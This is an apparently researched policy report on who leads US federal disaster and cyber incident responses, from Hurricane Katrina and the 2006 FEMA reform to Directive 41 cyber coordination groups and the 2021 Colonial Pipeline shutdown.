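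The Senate committee judged Louisiana more harshly than the White House did. It concluded that the state's lack of emergency management capacity was the main obstacle to a unified command there. Two days after the storm, Louisiana had a consultant explaining the incident command system to its staff. Training could not have solved every problem, however. William Carwile, FEMA's coordinating officer in Mississippi, said it is "difficult to build from the bottom up if there is no bottom". In New Orleans, the flood closed the emergency operations center, and the mayor spent nearly two days in a hotel without reliable communications.

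Because local government had collapsed, the White House also wanted the federal government to be able to take over the whole response from states and localities in "extraordinary circumstances" (Washington Times, 2006). Its review asked the Pentagon and DHS to plan for cases in which the military should lead. Congress instead focused on FEMA, which it reorganized in the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006.

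### Unclear leadership, late information and missing capacity

The Coast Guard, which was part of the same department as FEMA, performed well despite the confusion above it. Its crews rescued and evacuated more than 33,000 people, over six times as many as in an average year. Helicopter crews from Mobile were pulling people off roofs in Mississippi on the first night.

The Senate committee attributed the Coast Guard's performance to well-practiced hurricane plans and a willingness to send help without waiting for requests. The Coast Guard also had its own helicopters, boats and crews, so it could start work without DHS Secretary Michael Chertoff appointing anyone.

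FEMA's job depended far more on other organizations. It had no buses, trucks or ambulances of its own. It had only about 2,250 permanent employees, and about 17 percent of its positions were vacant when Katrina struck. Its national emergency response teams had shrunk from at least 125 members after September 11 to about 25. According to an appendix to the Senate committee's *Hurricane Katrina*, Brown told Bush after the 2004 Asian tsunami that FEMA lacked the resources for a catastrophe of that size. He also asked the White House for more money and staff. An earlier appointment or a clearer chain of command would not have given FEMA that money or staff in August 2005.

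The comparison is somewhat unfair to FEMA, since rescuing people by helicopter is easier to do alone than housing and feeding them. The Coast Guard's work also suffered when it needed others to take over. Rescuers from different agencies had no joint command, so several teams sometimes searched the same area while nobody searched others. They left many survivors on a raised highway interchange in 98-degree heat, with little shade and too few supplies. More helicopters would have brought more people there without providing what the survivors needed, which was someone to match the rescues with buses, water and medical care.

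Coordination failures also wasted equipment the government already had. The Interior Department repeatedly offered 300 boats, 11 aircraft and other equipment, but the plan gave it no formal part in search and rescue. Its offer of shallow-water boats apparently never reached the people running the rescues. The American Bus Association spent a day looking for the right person to talk to at FEMA.

The dispute over who led the response did its clearest harm in policing. Before the storm, DHS and the Justice Department had not settled how to share responsibility for public safety, and the Senate committee found that the resulting confusion contributed to a delay in sending federal officers. On August 31, New Orleans moved most of its police from rescue work to stopping looters. Reports of violence, many of them exaggerated, interrupted some rescue and medical missions. Federal, state and local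 police did not have a unified command in the city until September 6.

Late information probably did less damage than the contradictory levee reports suggest. Rescue was already the first priority on Monday, and crews could start saving people without knowing why the water was rising. The delay mattered more for the evacuation, which required hundreds of vehicles from elsewhere. FEMA staff at the Superdome asked for buses on Tuesday, and they began arriving in significant numbers on Wednesday evening. If Chertoff and Brown had understood the flooding on Monday afternoon, they might have saved most of a day. They could have saved more time by arranging the buses before landfall, since their own forecasts showed that the city could flood and that at least 100,000 residents had no way to leave.

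Some of the deaths had little to do with who led the federal response. At St. Rita's, a nursing home outside New Orleans, 34 residents drowned in the flood. Only an evacuation before the storm could reliably have saved them, and that was mainly a state and local responsibility.

The people at the New Orleans convention center have stronger grounds to blame the federal government. They gathered there because it was a large public building on high ground, but the city had never planned to use it as a shelter and had stocked no food or water. The governor's office knew about the crowds by Wednesday, August 31. Except for the sick and injured, the organized evacuation of the center did not begin until Saturday. By then, the authorities had moved more than 35,000 people out of the city.

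## Emergency management reform after Katrina and whether it settled who leads

Katrina exposed two disputes over leadership. The secretary of homeland security, the head of FEMA and two kinds of federal field official had overlapping roles, and President George W. Bush and Louisiana's governor disagreed about who should command the troops. Congress addressed the overlapping federal roles in the *Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006*, which Bush signed on October 4 of that year. It tried to address the dispute over troops by changing military law, but repealed one of those changes 15 months later.

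### What the 2006 act changed at FEMA

The act kept FEMA inside the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) but made it a distinct entity, and the secretary may not substantially reduce its functions unless Congress passes a law allowing it. FEMA's *Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act*, a training summary, notes that the agency also took over many functions of the department's Preparedness Directorate. The act reunited disaster planning and disaster response, which DHS had separated in 2005.

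During Katrina in 2005, FEMA's head, Michael Brown, bypassed Homeland Security Secretary Michael Chertoff and phoned the White House. The Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act gave Brown's successors, now called administrators, a legal right to advise the president as the principal adviser on emergency management. The president may also bring the administrator into the cabinet during a disaster, but the administrator still reports directly to the secretary.

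A legal right to give advice does not guarantee influence. According to the Congressional Research Service, President Clinton gave FEMA cabinet rank in 1996 under James Lee Witt, who had run Arkansas's emergency office when Clinton was governor. When TWA Flight 800 exploded that July, Clinton sent Witt to New York as his personal representative to evaluate the federal response. No later head of FEMA has sat in the cabinet. Witt's influence came largely from Clinton's trust in him, which Congress could not create by law.

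Congress also required FEMA administrators to have emergency management knowledge and at least five years of executive experience, an obvious response to Brown's appointment. Bush objected in his signing statement that the requirement limited his choice of nominees.

Another provision addressed the delays caused by waiting for states to ask for help. After a Stafford Act declaration, the president may now send federal aid to save lives without a specific request. Federal officials must notify the state, but the notice may not delay the deployment. The post-Katrina act also required the president to ensure that agencies had rosters of trained staff and operational plans listing the people and resources they would need.

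The act left Directive 5 in force, so the secretary of homeland security remained responsible for coordinating the federal response to large incidents. The act required the national response plan for disasters and terrorist attacks to include a clear chain of command, but it gave neither the secretary nor the administrator power to command other departments.

### The National Response Framework and the Principal Federal Official

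In 2008 the National Response Framework replaced the plan that had caused so much confusion during Katrina. The framework is always in effect, so the homeland security secretary no longer has to declare an Incident of National Significance. Agencies can start their emergency support functions without a Stafford Act declaration, although the funding still depends on one.

The post of Principal Federal Official, the secretary's representative in the field, took longer to disappear. The 2006 act barred this official from directing the federal coordinating officer or replacing the local incident command. The original plan had already denied the official authority over the coordinating officer, so the act mostly confirmed existing limits. Congress later barred DHS from spending money on the post in Stafford Act disasters, and the department stopped using it. The coordinating officer was again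 the senior federal official in charge of disaster relief on the ground.

This settled the conflict between the two field posts, but the secretary of homeland security was still the principal federal official at the national level under Directive 5. When the H1N1 influenza pandemic began in 2009, the Department of Health and Human Services was the lead agency but had no confirmed secretary. Janet Napolitano, the secretary of homeland security, served as the government's spokesperson until Kathleen Sebelius took office. Bob Roller of FEMA wrote in Domestic Preparedness that this caused coordination problems because Napolitano had no authority over the health officials carrying out their own legal duties. According to Roller, no secretary of homeland security since then has taken overall responsibility for a major incident outside the department's core work.

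### The Insurrection Act and dual-status commanders

The Insurrection Act is the main law that allows a president to use troops to enforce the law inside the United States. In October 2006 Congress amended it to cover natural disasters, epidemics and terrorist attacks. If such an event led to violence that a state's authorities could not control, the president could use the armed forces, including National Guard units called into federal service, to restore order without the governor's consent.

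Governors objected that this weakened their control of the Guard, and Congress repealed the change in January 2008. Both votes probably had little practical effect. Even the older wording let a president send troops without a governor's agreement in some cases of serious violence, and Bush had chosen not to use it in Louisiana. The new wording would have made sending troops without that agreement easier to justify, but it would not have solved the more common problem in Katrina, which was that Guard and active-duty units doing peaceful work did not know what each other were doing.

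Dual-status commanders were a better answer to the problem of divided military command. A dual-status commander leads both state National Guard troops and federal troops, answering to the governor for the Guard and to the president for the federal troops. The governor and the president must both agree to the appointment, and the two forces keep their different legal powers.

Placing National Guard and federal troops under a single "dual-status" commander was already an option when Governor Kathleen Blanco turned it down in 2005. Congress had made it easier to use in 2003, and commanders had used it for planned events such as the 2004 political conventions. Congress made it the usual arrangement for joint disaster responses by the two forces in a law signed at the end of 2011. Governors were more willing to accept it as a rule agreed in advance than Blanco had been during the crisis.

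Hurricane Sandy, which hit New Jersey and New York in October 2012, was the first large test of dual-status command. Both states had dual-status commanders within days, without a public fight like the one between Blanco and Bush. But each commander's authority ended at the state line, and the storm had damaged several states. GAO reported in 2013 that the command structure for federal forces across the region had been unclear, and that some troops had carried out missions without proper approval. Dual-status command therefore works best for a disaster in one state whose governor cooperates. It provides no rule for deciding which state gets scarce helicopters first, and no way for the president to overrule a governor who refuses to cooperate.

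### The Deepwater Horizon oil spill

On April 20, 2010, the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers. The well, owned by the oil company BP, released more than 200 million gallons of oil before engineers capped it in July. The National Contingency Plan, a separate set of rules under the oil pollution laws, applied to the spill, and there was no Stafford Act declaration.

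| | Stafford Act disaster | Large oil spill in coastal waters |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | State and local governments, with federal support | A Coast Guard officer, the federal on-scene coordinator |
| State's role | Decides what it needs and asks for it | Takes part in a unified command under federal direction |
| Who pays | Largely the federal government | The company responsible for the spill |
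| Who does much of the work | State and local agencies, and federal agencies on FEMA assignments | The company and its contractors, under federal supervision |

On paper, the Coast Guard had much stronger powers than the officials who led the response to Katrina. The on-scene coordinator could direct the cleanup, including BP's part in it. Nine days after the explosion, the government declared its first "Spill of National Significance". The secretary of homeland security appointed Admiral Thad Allen, who had taken over the Katrina response from Brown, as National Incident Commander to coordinate the whole government's response.

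The Coast Guard had legal power but lacked the means to close the well, which was almost a mile underwater. BP and its contractors had the underwater robots, the drilling ships and the engineers who understood the equipment. The government could order BP to act, but removing BP would have meant losing the people best able to do the work.

The government also depended on BP for much of its information. For weeks, the official estimate of the flow was 5,000 barrels a day. Government scientists later calculated that the well had initially leaked about 62,000 barrels a day. The low estimate made it harder to judge which methods might close the well. By July, Energy Secretary Steven Chu and scientists from the national laboratories were examining BP's plans closely, and they made BP test the well's pressure before deciding whether to leave the new cap closed. An agency can gain enough expertise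 to supervise a company, but here it took more than two months.

Governors and the presidents of Louisiana's parishes (its equivalent of counties) were used to the Stafford Act, so they expected to decide what their communities needed and have the federal government supply it. Under the oil spill plan, the Coast Guard instead decided where to send the floating barriers that hold back oil, and local officials accused it of ignoring them.

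Louisiana's governor, Bobby Jindal, also wanted to build long sand barriers offshore. Many scientists doubted the barriers would be finished in time to help. After a public campaign by state officials, the federal government approved part of the project and BP agreed to pay $360 million for it. The barriers caught very little of the oil. Jindal had no formal power to approve the barriers, but Allen could not easily ignore an elected governor whose coast was in danger.

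FEMA had a minor part in the response. According to the Congressional Research Service, FEMA sent staff who answered questions from local groups and businesses, helped with public information and provided language assistance. Giving FEMA the lead would not have closed the well sooner, since it knew less about deepwater drilling than the Coast Guard did. That change might have reduced friction with the parishes, but a Stafford Act response could also have moved costs from BP to taxpayers.

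Allen later asked for the conflict between the two systems to be resolved in law, policy and doctrine. Joint exercises would have helped too, because the parish presidents needed to know before the spill that they would not be in charge.

### Presidential Policy Directive 44

Oil spills have a law that names a leader, but some other incidents do not. President Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 44, issued in November 2016, covered incidents that need a coordinated federal response but have neither a Stafford Act declaration nor another law that makes the roles clear.

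The government had already improvised such an arrangement. In June 2014, when large numbers of unaccompanied children were arriving at the southwest border, Obama ordered a response across several departments. Customs and Border Protection and the Department of Health and Human Services were responsible for the children, but FEMA coordinated the response. Its administrator, Craig Fugate, told senators that FEMA could bring the agencies together and use interagency agreements to move money to agencies that had the capability but lacked funds.

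Directive 44 turned such improvisation into a procedure. The president names a lead agency, or the agencies involved agree on one, and that agency then decides which others should join the coordinating group and looks for gaps in the response. According to the Congressional Research Service, the lead agency can ask FEMA for help managing the incident, directly or through the secretary of homeland security.

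The directive created no new legal powers, and the lead agency has to find the money. It normally has to reimburse FEMA for its help, and FEMA may limit that help so it can carry out its own legal duties. An agency leading the response to an unfamiliar kind of emergency during a busy hurricane season might therefore get less help than it expected.

Choosing the lead agency could also cause delay. If two agencies both want the lead, or neither does, the president has to choose. That should be quick when the president is paying attention and the type of incident is obvious, but slower if the cause is unknown, because the cause might determine which agency has the most relevant authority.

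Obama also left Directive 5 unchanged, so the secretary of homeland security still has a claim to coordinate nearly every incident that Directive 44 covers. Roller pointed out that if the president makes DHS the lead agency, both directives apply, but they set different expectations for lead and supporting agencies. In practice, secretaries have mostly avoided conflict by not using their wider role under Directive 5.

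### Changes at FEMA in 2025 and 2026

President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and suggested dissolving FEMA in its current form. He set up a FEMA Review Council, chaired by the secretaries of homeland security and defense, to recommend changes.

The White House's *Executive Order 14239* (March 2025) gave the national security adviser 240 days to recommend changes to Directives 5 and 44 and other preparedness policies that would move away from an "all-hazards approach" (one system for every kind of emergency). It also required DHS to propose changes to the emergency support functions within a year. The order did not alter any agency's powers under existing law, so the Stafford Act and the 2006 act remained in force.

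The review was supposed to draw on the council's findings, but the 240-day deadline passed in November 2025 and the council did not approve its report until May 7, 2026. Both directives were still the federal guidance in June.

The council's first recommendation was that states, local governments, tribes and territories should lead disaster response while the federal government supports them, according to NSDA's *FEMA Review Council Releases Report* (2026). The Stafford Act was already based on this principle, and the larger change would be in how much federal help these governments receive. A summary by the Congressional Research Service (2026) lists proposals to raise the damage thresholds for federal aid, replace reimbursement for rebuilding with lump-sum grants, and reduce FEMA's staff. If these proposals reduced the number of major disaster declarations, more events would fall outside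 the system in which FEMA's lead is clearest.

The administration can change some of the criteria for declarations on its own, but many of the proposed changes to grants would probably need legislation. Members of Congress have introduced some bills that would make FEMA an independent cabinet-level agency and others that would abolish it and give states block grants.

In September 2026 Judge Susan Illston enforced the 2006 act's protection of FEMA against its own department, ruling that DHS had acted unlawfully in cutting FEMA's workforce during 2025. *Trump admin 'unlawfully usurped the authority' of FEMA* (Kalmbacher, 2026) reported her finding that DHS had taken over personnel decisions that belonged to FEMA and had violated both the 2006 act and a later spending law. *Federal judge rules Trump DHS plan for 50% FEMA staffing cuts* (ABC News, 2026) reported that DHS had planned to cut half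 the staff. The ruling shows that FEMA's separate standing has legal force, but it came months after many of the cuts. A ruling that slow would not help an agency that lost staff just before a hurricane.

The act's rules on qualifications protected the agency less. According to *FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed by Congress* (Frank, 2026), FEMA had no permanent administrator in Trump's second term until Cameron Hamilton took office in August 2026. Temporary leaders had run it for more than a year and a half.

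*A Redefinition of "Emergency Management" Could Upend FEMA's Mission* (Gardner, 2026) reports that Hamilton issued a memorandum in September redefining emergency management as coordinating emergency services so that people and property stay safe and essential work can continue. The definition in the 2006 act is much wider and includes preparing for disasters, recovering from them and reducing future damage. Although a memorandum cannot amend the statute, it can affect how FEMA's staff spend their time. Coordination during an emergency would remain central to FEMA's work under either definition.

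### Which events have a settled lead

The reforms made leadership clearest in hurricanes, floods and other disasters that receive a Stafford Act declaration. FEMA coordinates the federal response, one coordinating officer represents the government in the field, and the Disaster Relief Fund pays other agencies for their work. The remaining uncertainty is mainly about whether the president will declare a disaster and how much FEMA can provide. *FEMA's future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain* (Alex Brown, September 2026) reported that FEMA was rebuilding but that states did not know what support to expect.

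Presidents can bring some unfamiliar events into this system by reading the Stafford Act broadly, as Trump did when he approved major disaster declarations for COVID-19 in every state. Such declarations make FEMA's money and procedures available, but they do not give FEMA the technical knowledge that another agency or a company may have.

For other events, the lead still depends on a specialized law, a decision by the president or an agreement between agencies. Such events are fairly common. A House subcommittee counted 11 times in 2022 and 2023 when FEMA deployed to a disaster without a Stafford Act declaration. Directive 44 gives officials a sensible procedure for these cases, but a president can replace it at any time. The lead agency may also have to start without the authority, staff or money that FEMA has after a hurricane.

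## Presidential Policy Directive 41 and the groups that coordinate cyber responses

In July 2016, four months before Directive 44, President Obama issued separate rules for incidents on computer networks. The White House's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), usually known as Presidential Policy Directive 41, names several lead agencies rather than one and gives each a different task.

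This avoids the question of whether the event might be a crime, which caused so much trouble after TWA Flight 800. After a computer intrusion, the FBI can look for the attacker while another agency helps the victim repair its systems, and neither has to hand over the lead. The definition of a cyber incident covers any event on a computer network that endangers data, computers or the equipment they control, whether or not anyone intended it.

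### Four tasks and their leads

| Task | What it involves | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| Threat response | Collecting evidence, identifying the attacker, finding other victims and disrupting the attack | The Justice Department, through the FBI and a joint task force of investigators |
| Asset response | Giving victims technical help, fixing weaknesses and working out who else is at risk | The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), now through CISA |
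| Intelligence support | Analyzing the threat and identifying gaps in what the government knows | The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) |
| The victim's own response | Keeping services running, meeting legal duties and informing staff and customers | The affected federal agency, or the company if the victim is private |

The first two tasks overlap because the FBI and CISA both look for other victims and talk to the company under attack. Directive 41 requires them to share what they learn.

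Some government networks are exceptions. The defense secretary manages both threat and asset response on military networks, and the director of national intelligence does the same on intelligence agencies' networks. The White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) lets a civilian agency decide when to restart a system that hackers have broken into. If the attack affects several agencies or services to the public, the FBI, CISA and the White House budget office give the agency a written recommendation, but the agency still decides.

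Directive 41 puts no agency in charge of the whole response, so if the FBI and CISA disagree, they have to settle it between themselves or take it to the White House. Under the 2001 terrorism plan, by contrast, the FBI had the overall lead until the attorney general transferred it to FEMA.

### How officials score severity

Most of the special procedures apply only to a significant cyber incident. This is one likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. The White House published a severity schema with six levels alongside the directive:

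| Level | Name | Expected effect on those interests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | None of consequence, or nobody has substantiated the report |
| 1 | Low | An impact is unlikely |
| 2 | Medium | An impact is possible |
| 3 | High | A demonstrable impact is likely |
| 4 | Severe | A significant impact is likely |
| 5 | Emergency | An imminent threat to large-scale infrastructure services, the stability of the government or American lives |

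Incidents at Level 3 or above count as significant. To help choose a level, CISA rates an incident on eight factors, including how badly it disrupts services, how hard recovery will be and how much other sectors depend on the victim. A weighted average of the ratings gives a score from 0 to 100.

The score is less precise than it looks because officials have to estimate several factors before they know how far an intruder has got. In the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, nearly 18,000 customers could have received an infected update. The company later estimated that the hackers had compromised fewer than 100 of them, according to GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022).

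An incident also automatically counts as significant if a federal agency declares it a "major incident" under a separate law on government computer security. Five of the 24 largest agencies did so for SolarWinds. The White House set up a coordination group for SolarWinds and another for the attacks on Microsoft Exchange email servers a few months later, even though none of the 24 agencies had declared the Exchange attacks a major incident.

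### Who can form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group

For a significant incident, the agencies coordinate through a temporary body called a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. It can start in four ways:

- The Principals Committee or Deputies Committee of the National Security Council (NSC), made up of cabinet members and their deputies, can order it.
- The Cyber Response Group, a standing committee of senior officials that the NSC staff chairs, can order it.
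- Two or more of the agencies that usually attend the Cyber Response Group can request it.
- The government must form one if a significant incident affects certain critical companies. These are companies that the secretary of homeland security has identified as ones where a cyber incident could be catastrophic for a region or the country.

The government does not publish its list of those companies, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has followed the mandatory rule.

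The Cyber Unified Coordination Group normally includes the three federal lead agencies and the sector agency for any industry affected. It can also include states, foreign governments and companies. It does not command its members, and each agency keeps control of its own staff and equipment. Disputes go to the Cyber Response Group and, if necessary, the Deputies Committee. The coordination group dissolves when the remaining work no longer needs several agencies or special procedures.

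The annex also covers cyberattacks that cause physical damage, such as a hacked dam that floods a town. The cyber group is then supposed to combine with whichever agency or group is managing the physical effects. The annex does not specify who would lead the combined group. Such a disaster would probably bring in FEMA, which has more money and a clearer legal role than CISA.

### The groups that the government has announced

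The Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025) counted four publicly known groups by January 2025. There is a reasonable public record for three of them:

| | SolarWinds | Microsoft Exchange | Telecom networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in software that many federal agencies used | Hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security exploited unknown flaws in email servers | Chinese state hackers broke into AT&T, Verizon, Lumen and other companies |
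| Members | CISA, the FBI and ODNI, with support from the National Security Agency | The same agencies and about 10 companies | CISA, the FBI and ODNI |
| Duration | December 16, 2020, to April 2021 | March 16 to April 2021 | From October 8, 2024; still meeting daily in December |
| Review | An internal NSC review and a GAO report | A GAO report | An unfinished review by the Cyber Safety Review Board |

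The fourth group dealt with the war between Russia and Ukraine. The Congressional Research Service dates the group to 2023 and says its purpose was to prepare for and respond to effects inside the United States.

The strongest measure in the SolarWinds case came from CISA, not the coordination group. On December 13, 2020, three days before the agencies announced the group, CISA used its separate legal authority to issue emergency directives and ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the affected software or shut it down. It used the same authority on March 3, 2021, to order agencies to patch their Exchange servers or take them offline, and all 23 of the large civilian agencies complied.

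These orders did not apply to private companies, which was one reason to bring companies into the Exchange group. About 400,000 customers worldwide were at risk, and the government could not see most of their servers. The companies helped it track how many customers had installed the patch. Companies had also helped with SolarWinds, but only the Exchange group made them formal members, which The Washington Times (2021) described as a first. The White House closed both groups by April 19, 2021. Its *Statement by Deputy National Security Advisor for Cyber and Emerging Technology* (2021) cites a large increase in patching and a drop in the number of victims as the reasons.

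Work on an incident could continue after its coordinating group closed. In May 2021, after the SolarWinds group had dissolved, CISA published its full instructions for removing the Russian hackers from federal networks, and it was still checking agencies' progress in August.

Officials generally thought the two groups had worked well. Officials from three of the four agencies told GAO that regular meetings, daily at first, had improved coordination. This evidence is useful, but the officials were judging their own performance. They also described serious problems. They had no shared channel apart from email, and different classification levels slowed the flow of information between investigators, intelligence agencies and companies. A CISA official said it was difficult to pass on data from law enforcement. Health officials had made a similar complaint about the FBI during the anthrax attacks.

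### Missing reviews

The annex to Directive 41 requires a review whenever a coordinating group dissolves and a report to the Cyber Response Group within 30 days. The NSC carried out a 60-day review of the SolarWinds response but restricted its contents to official use. Several officials told GAO there would be no formal review of the Exchange response, even though the group handling it had tried out the new arrangement with companies.

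President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021 to investigate major incidents, somewhat as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes. The board was supposed to start with SolarWinds, but it never reviewed that incident or the 2021 Exchange attacks. It had begun examining the telecom intrusions when the new Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025.

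### Late or uncertain activation

The Congressional Research Service called the criteria for forming a group "equivocal and inconsistently applied". It could not establish whether the government had formed one for any of three other serious incidents:

- the 2021 shutdown of Colonial Pipeline
- the discovery later that year of a dangerous flaw in Log4j, a piece of software inside many other programs
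- the 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments

The government doesn't have to announce a group or report it to Congress, so some may have met in secret.

The known groups all formed long after the intrusions began. Hackers were inside SolarWinds's network by January 2019, almost two years before the group for that case formed. In the telecom case, a senior official said in December 2024 that the campaign had been under way for two years or more, according to Axios' *At least 8 U.S. telcos compromised in Chinese hack, White House says* (2024). Nearly all of this delay came from failing to detect the hackers, which no rule about which agency leads would have fixed.

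Once officials knew about an attack, the delays were much shorter. The SolarWinds group formed three days after CISA's emergency order, and the Exchange group formed 13 days after the order for that attack. In the telecom case, Microsoft had found some of the intrusions in September, and the deputies met to form the group on October 8 (Nakashima, *White House forms emergency team to deal with China espionage hack*; Congressional Research Service, 2024). Agencies could start work before a group formed because Directive 41 had already assigned their tasks. The 13-day delay probably mattered most to private owners of Exchange servers, since CISA's order did not cover them and the group's main innovation was to work with companies.

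### No authority over the victim

When a private company's network is attacked, the federal lead agencies mostly offer help that the company can refuse. Directive 41 also generally leaves it to the victim to tell other companies and the public. This encourages companies to call the FBI or CISA, because they need not fear that the government will announce the breach, but it can leave their customers uninformed.

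The FBI, CISA and the White House agreed about the problem in the telecom intrusions, but the government could do little by itself because the companies controlled the equipment. Two months after the group formed, the hackers were probably still in the networks. Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser, said they were likely to keep their access until the companies fixed their security, according to CyberScoop's *White House*. Later that month the government identified a ninth American victim, according to the Associated Press' *Chinese hacking campaign hit a 9th U.S. telecom firm, White House says* (2024).

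Investigators can sometimes act on private computers with a court's permission. In April 2021 the Justice Department obtained a warrant to remove web shells, small programs that let hackers control a server remotely, from American victims' Exchange servers. This closed one route for the hackers without waiting for each owner to act, but the owners still had to patch the underlying flaws. Altering the equipment that carries a phone company's calls would be much riskier.

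*How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, a 2026 essay by Andrew Faulhaber for the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the government has a similar problem internally, because CISA is supposed to coordinate the national response but cannot direct other agencies. Faulhaber proposes a lead agency with more authority and a permanent operations center where members of a coordination group could work in person if an attack cut communications. Working in the same place would have helped with some of the delays GAO described, but it would not let officials show classified material to people without clearances or make a company accept advice.

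### Watching an intruder or warning victims

Threat response and asset response can require opposite decisions about the same intruder. Suppose the FBI finds hackers in one company's network and sees them preparing to enter others. Watching them for another week might reveal who they are and which tools they use. CISA would want to warn the other companies immediately, but a warning could alert the hackers, who might change their methods or destroy evidence.

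Directive 41 requires agencies to balance investigations and national security against public safety and a quick return to normal operations, but it doesn't rank these goals. The 2001 terrorism plan ranked its priorities and put saving lives first. Under the directive, a coordination group must also protect intelligence sources and criminal investigations. Officials can therefore judge each case, but CISA has no rule to cite if the FBI wants to delay a warning.

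GAO found that sharing was slow but did not report that any agency had deliberately let an attack continue. The public would struggle to find out if one had, because the victims might never learn that they could have been warned.

Defenders sometimes have their own reason to wait, because if they shut one entrance before finding the others, the hackers can return through those. In the SolarWinds case, CISA therefore told agencies to work out how far the hackers had spread before removing them. In October 2024, investigators still didn't know how hackers had entered the telecom networks, which made it difficult to remove them.

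### The National Cyber Director and the sector agencies

Congress created the post of National Cyber Director in 2021, so Directive 41 gives it no role. SecurityWeek described the job as a way to better coordinate the response to attacks that involve several agencies. But the directive had already given that work to the NSC staff, and the law did not take it away from them. During the telecom response, Neuberger, who worked for the NSC, was the White House's main spokesperson. In 2026 Lawfare questioned whether the director's office was leading the administration's response to the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic. Two White House offices can therefore claim to coordinate cyber policy.

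The sector agencies have a narrower role, which is to help a coordination group understand what an outage would do to their industry. The Department of Energy joins the group if an attack affects power companies, for example, and the Treasury joins if it affects banks. Each agency must have a trained senior official ready to take part.

CISA is also the sector agency for communications, so it had both jobs in the telecom case. This avoided one possible dispute but did not guarantee good preparation. The Congressional Research Service noted that the federal plan for communications emergencies was nearly a decade old and assigned responsibilities to organizations that no longer existed.

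### The directive and the national plan in late 2026

Directive 41 appears to remain in force, although Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025) reported in December that the White House planned to re-examine it, including its lead agencies. The administration's cyber strategy came out on March 6, 2026, and had only four pages of substance, according to Ferren in *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short on China, Iran*. In June the president replaced two older directives on the security of military and intelligence systems, but not Directive 41, according to HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* (2026).

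DHS published the National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which turns the directive into procedures, in 2016, two years before Congress created CISA. CISA (2023) expected to publish a new version by the end of 2024 but released only a draft, on December 16. The draft separates detection, when officials decide whether an incident is significant, from the response that follows. This could make late activation less likely if officials followed the draft.

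CISA (2024) extended the public comment period for its draft update to the 2016 plan to February 14, 2025, by which time a new administration had taken office. The agency's website still described the update as a draft in August 2025, and no final version appears to have followed, which leaves the 2016 plan as the latest finished one. That plan includes no lessons from the SolarWinds, Exchange or telecom intrusions.

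Some large companies have started their own planning. In February 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, AT&T, Berkshire Hathaway Energy and others launched the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure. *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* (Geller, 2026) reported that the alliance's biggest goal was to change how the country plans for a major cyber crisis, and that some infrastructure operators were losing faith in the government's willingness and ability to help them. The alliance could improve coordination among its members, which already control much of the equipment the government would need to protect. Smaller utilities and hospitals without their own security teams would still depend heavily on CISA.

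## DOE, TSA, CISA and the FBI in the Colonial Pipeline shutdown

In May 2021, Colonial Pipeline, a private company, shut down the largest fuel pipeline in the United States for more than five days after criminals attacked its business computers. The pipeline runs from Gulf Coast refineries to New York Harbor and normally carries about 100 million gallons of gasoline, diesel and jet fuel a day, roughly 45 percent of what the East Coast uses.

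Directive 41 had already made the FBI responsible for the investigation and CISA responsible for helping the victim. It provided much less guidance on gas stations running out of fuel, and several other agencies had some authority over pipelines or fuel.

### From the ransom note to the restart

Joseph Blount, Colonial's chief executive, said in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2021) that an employee found a ransom note on the company's business network just before 5 a.m. on Friday, May 7. The attackers had used DarkSide, ransomware whose developers let other criminals use it for a share of the proceeds. They had copied nearly 100 gigabytes of data and encrypted the company's files. They probably got in through an old remote-access account that needed only a password.

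The employee told a control center supervisor, who ordered the pipeline shut down. Staff began at 5:55 and by 6:10 had confirmed that all 5,500 miles were out of service. They had no evidence that the ransomware had reached the separate computers that control the pipeline, but they could not rule it out. Colonial lets any employee stop work that seems unsafe, which allowed the supervisor to make the most consequential decision of the crisis about an hour after the note appeared.

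At first nobody knew whether the pipeline had also been physically attacked. Over the following days Colonial's staff drove more than 29,000 miles along the route to check for damage.

The ransom note demanded $4.8 million, or $9.6 million if Colonial delayed. Blount decided on Friday evening to negotiate, and on Saturday, May 8, negotiators working for Colonial paid 75 bitcoins, then worth about $4.4 million. On Sunday the Department of Transportation let drivers carrying fuel in 17 states and Washington, D.C., work longer hours.

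On Monday, May 10, President Biden's homeland security adviser, Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, told reporters there was no supply shortage, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2021). Breaking Defense's *CISA Lacks Key Data on Colonial Hack* (2021) reported that Colonial temporarily restored service between North Carolina and Maryland that night.

By Tuesday evening the EPA and the Department of Energy had found "extreme and unusual fuel supply circumstances", and the EPA had relaxed its gasoline standards in Washington, D.C., and three states. Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm still refused to call the situation a shortage. She blamed a "supply crunch" on drivers hoarding gasoline, according to the Washington Examiner's *Daily on Energy*.

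Colonial began restarting the whole system on Wednesday evening, May 12, and was delivering to all its markets on Thursday. Many gas stations stayed empty for longer. PBS's *White House press secretary Jen Psaki holds briefing* reported that about 65 percent of stations in North Carolina, and nearly half in Georgia and South Carolina, had no gasoline. Senator Josh Hawley put the total number of empty stations at nearly 16,000. The national average price passed $3 a gallon that week for the first time since 2014.

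### Which agency held which powers

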